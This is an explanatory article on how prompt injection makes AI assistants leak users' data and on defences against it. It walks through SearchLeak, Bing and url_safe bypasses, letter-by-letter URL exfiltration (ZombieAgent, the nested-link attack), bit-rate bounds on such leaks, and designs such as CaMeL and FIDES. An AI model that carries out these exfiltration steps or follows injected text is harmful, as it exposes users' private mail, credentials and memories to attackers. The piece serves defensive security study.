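The same weakness appeared a year later on another Microsoft host in SearchLeak, an attack that chained three flaws (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). First, the victim clicked a link that contained a search query, and Copilot treated its text as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put the title of a message, which could contain a login code, into the address of an image.

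Next, Microsoft's software was supposed to turn any such image into harmless text, but did so only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. Finally, the CSP permitted all hosts under bing.com. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's own servers fetch the picture, so the attacker's server received the title from Bing.

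In 2023 Microsoft fixed Bing Chat with a policy that permitted only Bing's hosts, which seemed safe. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and assigned it a CVE number on 4 June 2026, The Next Web reports. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to do anything, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted host that fetches URLs for its users as a possible route for leaking data, and to clean an answer before the browser displays any of it.

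Both attacks would also evade a monitoring system that ignores traffic to permitted hosts. To detect them, the system has to look inside each request for a second address and check that too.

### A test for each entry

In all these cases the software correctly determined whether a host was on the list, but a defender needs to know who can read the data once it arrives. A list entry is safe only if, for every request it lets through, no attacker can read what arrives or anything the recipient passes on as a result.

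This test is demanding because it covers every request that an entry allows. An entry for docs.google.com allows harmless requests for the user's own documents, but it also allows submissions to a stranger's form, which can leak data. One such function is enough to make the entry unsafe. Whether a request is safe therefore depends on the host, path and account together, and sometimes on the operation requested.

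Suppose the firm where Priya does the accounts wants three entries for her assistant.

A firm's Content Security Policy (CSP) might permit `https://static.firm.example/logos/`, a folder on a server that the firm owns and whose log only two administrators can read. Outsiders can't read data sent there as long as nothing in the folder redirects visitors or fetches addresses for them. The firm should also check the rest of the host, because a redirect can lead the browser outside the folder. It also has to keep renewing the domain so that no one else can register it.

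The entry `*.storage.example` permits every customer's address at a storage provider, so an attacker can rent one for a few pounds and receive data there. The firm can instead list only its own address, `firm.storage.example`. This prevents the leak if outsiders cannot read the firm's files and the assistant cannot make them public.

`api.ledger.example` belongs to an online bookkeeping service. All customers use the same host, and a key in each request identifies the account. The entry fails for the same reason as Anthropic's API did, so the firm needs a proxy that accepts only its own key. But if the service can email invoices to any address, an injection could still make the assistant put the payroll password in an invoice and send it to the stranger, using the firm's key. The proxy would have to block that function, or the firm would have to switch it off.

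PromptArmor similarly recommends judging an entry by whether an outsider can monitor an address on the host, use a different API key there, have data submitted to a place the outsider controls, or own the domain. These criteria are a good start, but they do not mention redirects or services that fetch addresses, so someone using them could easily approve bing.com.

The harder problem is that the answers depend on how other companies' services work. A provider can add a preview function or a public sharing option without telling the firms that list its host. A safe entry can become unsafe even if the list and the domain's owner stay the same, so the firm has to repeat the test from time to time.

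### Blocked work and ignored warnings

Narrow lists also block legitimate requests, including some that resemble leaks. trackr.live's examples include links to private cloud files with long signatures in the address, and requests to services that draw a chart from data in the address. It recommends running a new CSP in report-only mode long enough to cover quarterly jobs. The chart services are hard to judge by the test above because they are supposed to receive the data. A company that permits one has to decide whether it trusts the operator with the contents of its charts.

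Many products ask the user what to do when a request's destination isn't on the list. This lets the work continue, but the protection depends on how carefully users read the question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

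If users approved hostile requests at the same rate, asking for their approval would lower P(C | F) only from 1 to 0.93. They may well approve hostile requests less often, since most of the requests they approved were presumably legitimate, but Anthropic does not report that rate separately.

Users also look for ways to avoid approval prompts. In the Cursor forum thread *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*, a reply suggests a setting that lets all browser actions run without confirmation, but warns that the agent can then go to any site and send data. On a Google forum, a user who posted *Browser Allow List not available* had added hundreds of addresses to Antigravity's list by hand and wanted a faster way to add more. Probably no one has considered what each of those sites does with incoming data.

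A fixed boundary can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed inside it. Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. A fixed boundary works best when the task needs only a few known hosts, as Priya's bookkeeping does.

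An assistant that searches the web has no short list of permitted destinations. OpenAI expects strict lists to produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. A participant in the Cursor thread suggested preventing data from being inserted into the address, and OpenAI has chosen a similar approach for ChatGPT, checking whether the exact address was already public.

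## Rules about individual URLs and the information that still escapes

Under a *URL provenance rule*, the software lets an agent fetch an address only if it came from an approved source and the model did not compose it. The rule relies on the fact that an address that was on the web before Priya opened her chat, or that she typed herself, cannot contain what the assistant later found in her mailbox.

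Such a rule suits an assistant that searches the whole web, because nobody has to judge whether a host is trustworthy. The agent may even request a page from the attacker's own server, provided the address already existed. The rule doesn't affect the injection itself, so P(F) stays the same. It lowers P(C | F) by blocking the attacker's most convenient channel, an address with the secret written into it.

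### OpenAI's check, step by step

OpenAI described its version in January 2026. It applies when ChatGPT is about to load a page or an image without a click from the user.

1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds, builds an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to fetch an address, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
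3. If the address is there, the agent loads it automatically.
4. If it is not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

As far as Rehberger understands the product, a URL that the user enters in a message also counts as safe for the rest of that chat. Rehberger discusses the check and OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, on Embrace The Red.

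The crawler must collect addresses independently of users' traffic. Otherwise, an address containing Priya's password could enter the index after one approved request and pass automatically from then on. The match must also be exact, because if the software compared only the host and the path, an attacker could put the password in the query string.

Both conditions produce false alarms. The crawler has probably not fetched an article that went online a minute ago, and it should never fetch a document that someone shares by private link. Requests for these addresses may be harmless, but the software cannot verify them.

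OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself. The check does not make the page's content trustworthy, and it does not stop the agent from writing a secret into a pull request.

OpenAI describes Safe Url as a way to detect conversation data being sent out, but the index lookup only checks whether a URL is already in the index. It can therefore flag a new URL that contains nothing private and miss a secret conveyed by a request for a known one.

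### How the check developed

The first version was `url_safe`, the image check OpenAI introduced in December 2023. Willison (2023) found it "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside hosts. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. The address for *a* passed but the one for *d* did not, for no apparent reason. Rehberger suggested limiting the number of images in each answer.

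Later attacks also used a separate address for each letter. In *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, the security company Tenable inferred from experiments that `url_safe` considered the reputation of the domain, the subdomain, the parameters and the conversation. Addresses on bing.com always passed. Bing gives each search result a fixed bing.com address that redirects to the page, so Tenable got Bing to index one page for every letter. An injection then made ChatGPT spell out private data with the matching Bing links, which the attack did not need to alter.

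Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the company on 11 July 2025 that it had improved the check. Rehberger had also found a way past the check, which let the author of a web page or PDF obtain the user's past chats. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes this bypass. OpenAI's changes around August stopped the attacks Rehberger had shown.

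After ShadowLeak, OpenAI also prohibited ChatGPT from modifying addresses, so it refused to add parameters even when instructed to. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company got around this with an email that listed a ready-made address for every letter and digit and one for the space. ChatGPT opened the addresses that spelled the secret. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it.

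This makes the attack harder, because addresses invented for one email are unlikely to be in a public index. However, OpenAI's paper concedes that an attacker can still use addresses the crawler has already recorded, and Embrace The Red points out that any larger website or blog probably has 36 of them.

### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Anthropic's web-fetching tool for developers, `web_fetch`, has had a provenance rule since its release in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the address must have appeared in a user message, in the result of a tool that the developer's software runs, or in an earlier result from Anthropic's own search or fetch tool. Claude therefore cannot fetch an address it has made up. The software looks for the address in the conversation and keeps no index of the web. Willison found the same restriction when he tested the consumer version of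 Claude.

Anthropic warns developers of a "residual risk" and advises them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Willison identified one source of that risk when the tool came out. Many applications paste emails or documents into messages that the API labels as the user's, so links written by a stranger are treated as if the user had provided them.

A tool can also repeat the model's own words. Suppose Claude writes a short program that prints an address containing the payroll password. When the developer's software runs the program and returns the output, the address appears in a tool result, so `web_fetch` accepts it even though the model composed it. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of a later version of the documentation, warns of this case and adds that an error message that quotes its input can have the same effect. The software only tests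 whether the address occurs in the right part of the conversation, which doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

Developers can now use the `url_sources` setting to exclude particular tools, or to accept only the tools they name. Accepting only named tools is safer, because a tool added later stays excluded until someone allows it. `web_fetch` also refuses a URL that appears to contain a password or an API key, unless the user or the operator supplied that credential. This would catch some careless leaks, but a salary or a home address is harder to recognise.

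### The nested-link attack

Willison (2026) describes an attack by Ayush Paul in which Claude leaked data without composing any URLs itself. Paul built a website that posed as a service protected against abuse that required AI assistants to identify their user. It had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude followed the link for the first letter of the user's name, found more links on the next page, and continued letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which were in Claude's memories of earlier conversations.

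Paul's server showed the hostile page only to visitors whose requests contained the label "Claude-User", which Claude's fetching tool sends, so a person who checked the site in an ordinary browser would have found nothing wrong.

The rule had allowed each of these requests, because Paul's pages were fetch results and Anthropic's documentation had listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source from the beginning. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* says prevents the attack "for now". The fix also limits ordinary users, because Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the user or a search provides the chapter's address.

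Developers do not get this protection automatically. The Chinese edition is more recent than the fix, since its examples use Claude Opus 5.5, but it still lists links from fetched pages as permitted by default. To get the stricter behaviour, developers have to exclude `web_fetch` results through `url_sources`. Even then, links from search results remain available, and Tenable's experiment with Bing shows that an attacker can get a page for each letter of the alphabet into a search engine.

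### How much a choice can carry

Paul wrote every address before knowing the user's name, and learned the name from which addresses Claude requested. Any rule that permits several addresses leaves this channel open. P(C | F) only distinguishes open channels from closed ones, so it is of little help here. The important quantity is how much information gets through, measured in bits.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An observer who sees a request for one of N equally likely addresses learns log2(N) bits. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits, or one character from a 36-symbol alphabet. A random 20-character token over the same alphabet holds about 103 bits, so leaking it takes 20 requests, made in order. With a million addresses, each request carries about 19.9 bits, and six requests are enough.

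In general, r requests among N addresses can form N^r different sequences, so they carry at most

r × log2(N) bits

N includes only addresses whose requests the attacker can observe, usually those on the attacker's own server. The formula leaves out timing. If the injection can make the model pause between requests, the length of each pause carries additional information.

The number of requests depends heavily on the kind of secret:

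| Secret | Bits | Requests with 36 addresses | Requests with 1,000 addresses | Requests with 1,000,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Random 20-character token | 103.4 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 24,000 | 4,643 | 2,409 | 1,205 |

Without a provenance rule, an address of 8,000 characters could carry the whole page in one request. At six bits per character it holds 48,000 bits, about 2,400 times as much as a choice among a million addresses and 9,300 times as much as a choice among 36. The rule therefore protects documents well, because leaking one would take thousands of requests to one site, which an operator can easily notice or block. It is a weak defence for a login code, and a single request can reveal whether Priya's firm will accept a takeover offer.

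These figures assume random secrets. Names, cities and employers are easier to steal because the attacker can often narrow down the possible values in advance. If the attacker knows that Priya works for one of a thousand local firms, they can create a page for each firm, and a single request to one of those pages reveals the employer.

Blocking some of the attacker's addresses achieves little. In Rehberger's 2023 test, `url_safe` blocked three quarters of them. A request to one of the nine that passed still carries 3.2 bits, so leaking the token would take 33 requests instead of 20, or 65% more, provided the model could convert the token into a code with nine symbols.

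The two vendors' rules limit N in different ways. Under OpenAI's rule, the attacker has to publish the addresses in advance and get the crawler to record them. Embrace The Red considers a vocabulary of thousands feasible. As OpenAI describes the check, an address passes if it matches the index, no matter who composed it, so the attacker would not need to list a million numbered pages in the email. However, it may be difficult to get a million pages from an obscure site indexed.

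Anthropic's rule requires addresses to appear in the conversation, so the length of the text limits how many there can be. A 100 kB page, which Anthropic gives as typical for large documentation, has room for about 3,300 links of 30 characters each. If the tool may follow such links, nine choices among them are enough to leak the token.

An operator can also limit r. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) reports that ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt at the time, which limited a letter-by-letter attack to ten characters per prompt. If the user continues the conversation, such a cap only slows the attack, because the injection can resume with the next message. Radware got ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory, so the leak continued in new chats. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting also limits fetches per turn, and it has no default value.

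A cap is also much less effective when N is large. With 36 addresses, five requests reveal five characters of the token and leave 15 unknown. With a million addresses, five requests carry 99.7 of the token's 103.4 bits, which leaves about 13 possible tokens, and the attacker can try them all.

### Caching and a ban on repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two further limits in the Embrace The Red article on OpenAI's paper. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it when the agent asks for the page again, or forbid the agent to visit the same address twice in a session. With either limit, the attacker's server sees at most one request for each address. Tenable's example of a leaked word, "Hello", would reach the server without its second L.

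Tenable noticed a cache of this kind in ChatGPT in 2025. When its researchers asked about an address ChatGPT had already opened, ChatGPT answered without visiting the page again.

Suppose the observer sees only which of m addresses the agent fetched, not the order or number of visits. Each address is either fetched or not, so there are 2^m possible observations, which reveal at most m bits. With 36 addresses, the limit is 36 bits, which is still more than enough to leak a login code but leaves about 67 bits of the token unknown, far too many to guess.

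However, the observer usually sees the order of the requests as well, because a server log records the time of each one. Rehberger noted in 2023 that a browser may send several image requests at once and that they can arrive out of order, which is an obstacle. An agent that reads one page before requesting the next avoids this problem, because its requests arrive in sequence. Visiting each of 36 addresses once in a chosen order can carry about 138 bits. Without repeats, the token takes 23 requests, only three more than with repeats allowed.

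An attacker can also leak data without relying on the order of requests. Radware numbered its addresses by position, so that `a0` stood for an *a* in the first place and `a1` for an *a* in the second. A token of 20 characters, with 36 possible characters in each place, needs 20 × 36 = 720 addresses. The agent visits only 20 of them, each once, so neither a cache nor a ban on repeats interferes. The limit of m bits still holds, but m is now 720. In principle, 104 addresses would be enough if each stood for one bit of the token, but the agent would then make about 52 requests on average.

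Rehberger's proposals therefore force the attacker to get more addresses approved. This is a significant obstacle under OpenAI's rule, which requires each address to be in the index, but a small one where a fetched page may supply hundreds of links. A cache filled before the conversation begins, as in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, is a much stronger defense, because choosing an address then sends nothing to the attacker's server.

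### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode data in the amount it charges, in whether it has a shared file locked at a given moment, or in the load it places on the computer, which another program can measure.

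Lampson used the term *covert channel* for paths that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the computer. A service's bill is supposed to carry some information, so Lampson called it a legitimate channel. A choice among permitted web addresses resembles the bill, because a request has to identify the page the client wants. Later writers often use *covert* more loosely, for both kinds of channel.

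For both kinds, Lampson's principle was that the customer, not the confined program, must determine what goes into the channel. Suppose Priya lists the pages she wants before the assistant reads any mail, and the software fetches all of them in that order at a fixed pace. The stranger's email then has no influence on the requests, so nothing escapes through them. This could work for a weekly report that always uses the same five sites, but not for open-ended research, where the content of one page determines which page the assistant needs next. An operator who wants that flexibility has to accept a leak of up to r × log2(N) bits and can only try to keep it small.

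### What a user can judge from a warning

Users may still need an address that fails the check, so OpenAI sometimes leaves the decision to them. A dialog titled "Check this link is safe" warns that the link is not verified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. If something looks wrong, OpenAI advises against opening the link and suggests asking the model for another source or a summary.

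The dialog makes a silent leak visible, and a careful user will recognise a password in plain text. Many addresses are harder to read. Suppose Priya sees this one:

`https://invoices.example/view?id=N5XW4ZLZ`

The last eight characters could be an invoice number or an encoded password. Ordinary websites use many codes like this in their addresses, so an unreadable string is poor evidence of an attack. In ShadowLeak, the model encoded the employee's details before sending them, which would have made them just as hard to spot in a dialog.

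A leak that encodes data in the choice of which addresses to load may never trigger the warning, because addresses in the index load automatically. If the attacker uses a set of addresses, one for each letter, that are not in the index, Priya might see 20 warnings in a row, each for an address ending in a single letter. No single address would make her suspicious, but the repetition should.

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* suggested asking for confirmation before opening any link, or refusing to open links when the prompt contains pasted text. Refusing links after a paste addresses a weakness in treating whatever the user enters as safe. Samoilenko's 2023 attack added text to what a visitor copied from a website, which could include a list of the attacker's URLs. Asking for confirmation would catch more leaks, but it would also produce the constant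 warnings that OpenAI built its index to avoid.

OpenAI's warnings should be rare enough that users still read them, although the approval rate among Claude Code users gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI has not published how often people open the link despite the warning.

A warning would be more useful if it gave users information they could judge. Priya cannot decode the string at the end of the address, but she knows she asked for a summary of her mail. If the dialog showed her that the address came from an unknown sender's email, and that the assistant had just searched her mailbox for a password, she would have good reason to refuse. The software can show this only if it tracks where each piece of text came from.

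## Controls that follow the data: inspection, labels and separation

Priya's assistant sometimes has to answer a supplier it has never written to, so nobody could have listed the address in advance. When destinations must stay open like this, a control has to depend on what the assistant is sending. The most direct such control is *content inspection*, which scans outgoing data for secrets before letting it pass.

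### Scanning what leaves

A simple scanner compares each outgoing message with a list of known secrets, or with patterns such as the format of a card number. This works against accidental leaks, because nobody has tried to disguise the data. When the assistant attached the salary list to an agenda by mistake, the recipient was an approved contact, but a scanner that recognises payroll files would have stopped the message.

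An attacker can tell the model to disguise the secret. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built a scanner that undid Base64 and several other encodings before looking for the secret, but a simple letter substitution that it did not decode got past it every time. A developer can add that substitution to the scanner, and the attacker can then switch to another. A private code makes the secret look like a random string, which is common in ordinary web addresses. The attacker is limited mainly by which encodings the model can carry out correctly.

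The scanner fails when the secret is a fact, because the model can paraphrase it. If Priya's firm would accept a takeover at two million pounds, the model can say this in many ways that share no phrase with the original document. A second language model could judge the meaning of each message, but it would have the same difficulty as the detectors for incoming mail, because whether a sentence about a price is a leak depends on context outside the message.

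The attacker can also split the secret, for example by sending a 20-character password in ten requests of two characters each. No pair of characters is suspicious on its own. Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests to find such leaks and limiting how many an agent may make in a session. These measures help against a fast, clumsy leak, but a patient attacker can send the pieces out of order among normal traffic.

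Even a perfect scanner could not identify leaks from content alone, because bank details that belong in an email to the payroll provider would be a leak in an email to a stranger. Both groups of researchers therefore favour controls that follow data from its origin, even when its form changes.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Taint tracking* means labelling data by origin or sensitivity and carrying the labels through every step, so that a rule can act on them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted this idea, which dates from the 1970s, to agents at Microsoft. In its simplest form there are two labels for trust (trusted and untrusted) and two for secrecy (public and secret). Data derived from several inputs takes the more restrictive label of each kind. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and secret if any input was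 secret. The usual symbol for this operation, called a *join*, is ⊔:

label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2)

Suppose the stranger's email tells Priya's assistant to mail the payroll password to an outside address.

| Step | What enters the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| 2 | The stranger's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
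| 3 | The message with the password | trusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

The model now outputs a call to `send_email`, which inherits the label of the context. The software lets a message go to an outsider only if the decision to send it arose in a trusted context or the message contains nothing secret. This call meets neither condition, so the software refuses it. Encoding or rewording the password makes no difference, because the label depends on what the model had read when it wrote the message.

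The rule allows the other three combinations. If Priya asks the assistant to send the password to an outside accountant and it has read nothing untrusted, it sends the message because she made the decision. If the assistant has read only the stranger's email, it may reply because it has no secret to leak. The rule blocks only the lethal trifecta, and it applies at each tool call instead of once for the whole product.

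The label "secret" is too coarse for real data, so Costa and colleagues also use a list of permitted readers. Data drawn from two documents may go only to people on both lists. If Priya, Anna and Tom may read one document, and Anna, Tom and the auditor may read another, a summary of both may go only to Anna and Tom. For actions that could do damage other than leaking data, such as deleting files, the system can require a trusted context regardless of the secrecy label.

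### What a practical system gives up

The strict standard for such systems is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that changing the secrets not change anything an outsider can observe. One could test Priya's assistant by running it twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. The assistant fails if an outsider can tell the runs apart.

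Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into something an outsider receives, but it does not cover what the outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. The agent's choice between two fixed web pages can still reveal whether Priya's firm will accept the takeover offer, even though neither address contains secret data. The proof also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, so the covert channels that Lampson described remain.

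They accept this because full noninterference would in effect forbid any action visible to outsiders once the agent has read something secret. Under that rule, Priya's assistant could not email anyone outside the firm after opening a private message, even about something unrelated. Explicit secrecy stops the leaks that carry the most data, while limits on how many requests an agent can make restrict the smaller ones.

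### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A larger practical problem is that labels spread. The software cannot reliably determine which passages in a language model's context influenced an answer, so it has to apply the labels of all of them to the answer. In the example, the context stays untrusted and secret after the third step, so the software blocks every later message to an outsider, including a harmless reply to a supplier. When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to an ordinary agent, its completion rate on the Slack tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 93% to 20%.

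One remedy is to find the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate it from only those, which can justify a less restrictive label. Most recent designs instead keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. This is a form of *capability isolation*, which splits a system so that the part that reads untrusted text has neither the secret nor the means to send it.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early form of separation that uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, as in "show the user `summary1`", and ordinary software fills in the text afterwards. The quarantined model may still hold private data, so the protection in this version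 comes from its lack of tools.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns differ in what an injection can still change.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
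|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Alter the contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
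| Dual LLM | The planner handles results from a quarantined model without reading them | Falsify those results |
| Code then execute | The model first writes a program, which then calls the tools and quarantined models | Alter data inside the program but not add steps to it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

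The last pattern addresses text that a malicious user types or an honest user pastes from an attacker's site. The other designs in this section trust the user's request completely, so a copied snippet like Samoilenko's could enter the plan.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they do not offer these patterns as a way to secure an agent that can do anything. A firm that wants a guarantee has to decide in advance what its agent will not do.

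### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

The Dual LLM pattern protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

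CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, was designed to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him of a meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
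address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the request alone, before anything reads the email. An injection in the email cannot add a step.
2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It attaches permissions, called *capabilities*, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
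3. Since `address` came from an email, it carries the email's origin with it.
4. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks those permissions. If the address is not a trusted one, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

Independent tests confirm CaMeL's security but show that it fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL with its policies switched on, 18 of 48 tasks. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

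Both low figures come from developers of competing systems, and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so they may understate what a well-tuned installation could do. Both still indicate that strict policies block a large share of legitimate work. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

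### FIDES: deciding step by step

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what the planner can do next.

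A restricted answer is a compromise. Suppose Priya wants a calendar entry if any of her three newest emails proposes a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model for a yes or no, which can hardly contain an injection, and reads only that answer. If it is yes, a second query stores the meeting details in a variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. A stranger can still cause a false appointment, but cannot make the planner search for passwords. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in the system they tested.

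Their tests used GPT-4o, a current OpenAI model at the time. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the number of successful attacks in a separate test. The attack counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
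| Ordinary | on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding text from the planner stopped most attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. Averaged over the four areas, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. A stronger model helped, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks.

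The zeros depend on correct labels, which were easier to assign in the experiment because the injections were known. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections used it. A firm labelling its own mail doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, an injection there can pass the trust checks.

The basic version of FIDES also checks tool calls but treats the answer to the user as harmless. This would be a serious omission for leaks through Markdown images. Costa and colleagues note that the software can apply its policies to answers too, and a product that displays images or links would have to apply them there.

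### Where labels get lost

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator assigned them work. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database reached the coordinator correctly labelled as untrusted. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instructions to the notification agent, which treats its instructions as trusted. That agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

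Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the labels attached. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The drop from 0.2% is small, but the earlier case showed that a system can still leak data even when each agent is protected individually.

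Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking must follow data when an agent paraphrases it, lets it influence a decision, or saves it in notes for later sessions. Their system, NeuroTaint, found such flows more reliably than FIDES in 400 test scenarios. It works offline, so it can help an investigator reconstruct a leak but does not block one as it happens.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

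Some tasks cannot be planned before the agent reads the data. If Priya asks the assistant to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, the file determines the steps, and a policy that keeps untrusted text from influencing payments will block the task. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of office tasks. In CaMeL, data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add new ones.

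This is especially awkward for an agent that controls a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out every branch in advance. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer it between branches. For example, the agent could mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice, click it as planned, and end up on a malicious site. Data policies are also hard to apply, because the effect of a click at given coordinates depends on what is on the screen.

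A system can also ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries not to break the policies. If it needs to read an untrusted email, it can ask the user to *endorse* it, which changes the email's label to trusted. For an email listing ten things to do, this takes one approval instead of ten. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

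By this measure, labels save work because they let the software skip questions that an ordinary agent would have to ask. But endorsement makes a single approval much more powerful. If Priya endorses an email with hidden white text, she removes the protection for everything in it, including the hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop harmful requests, and they leave the design of a trustworthy approval screen to future work. That assumption is optimistic, given how readily Claude Code users approve requests.

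### Who writes the policies

In CaMeL, a policy is a small Python function that receives a tool call and the permissions of its inputs, then allows or refuses the call. Someone has to write and maintain the policies for the tools. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any design that makes end users think about such rules. An administrator at Priya's firm would have to decide who may read each kind of document and whether a supplier's address counts as trusted. This is easier for email because the software can treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, though someone may have shared the message more widely.

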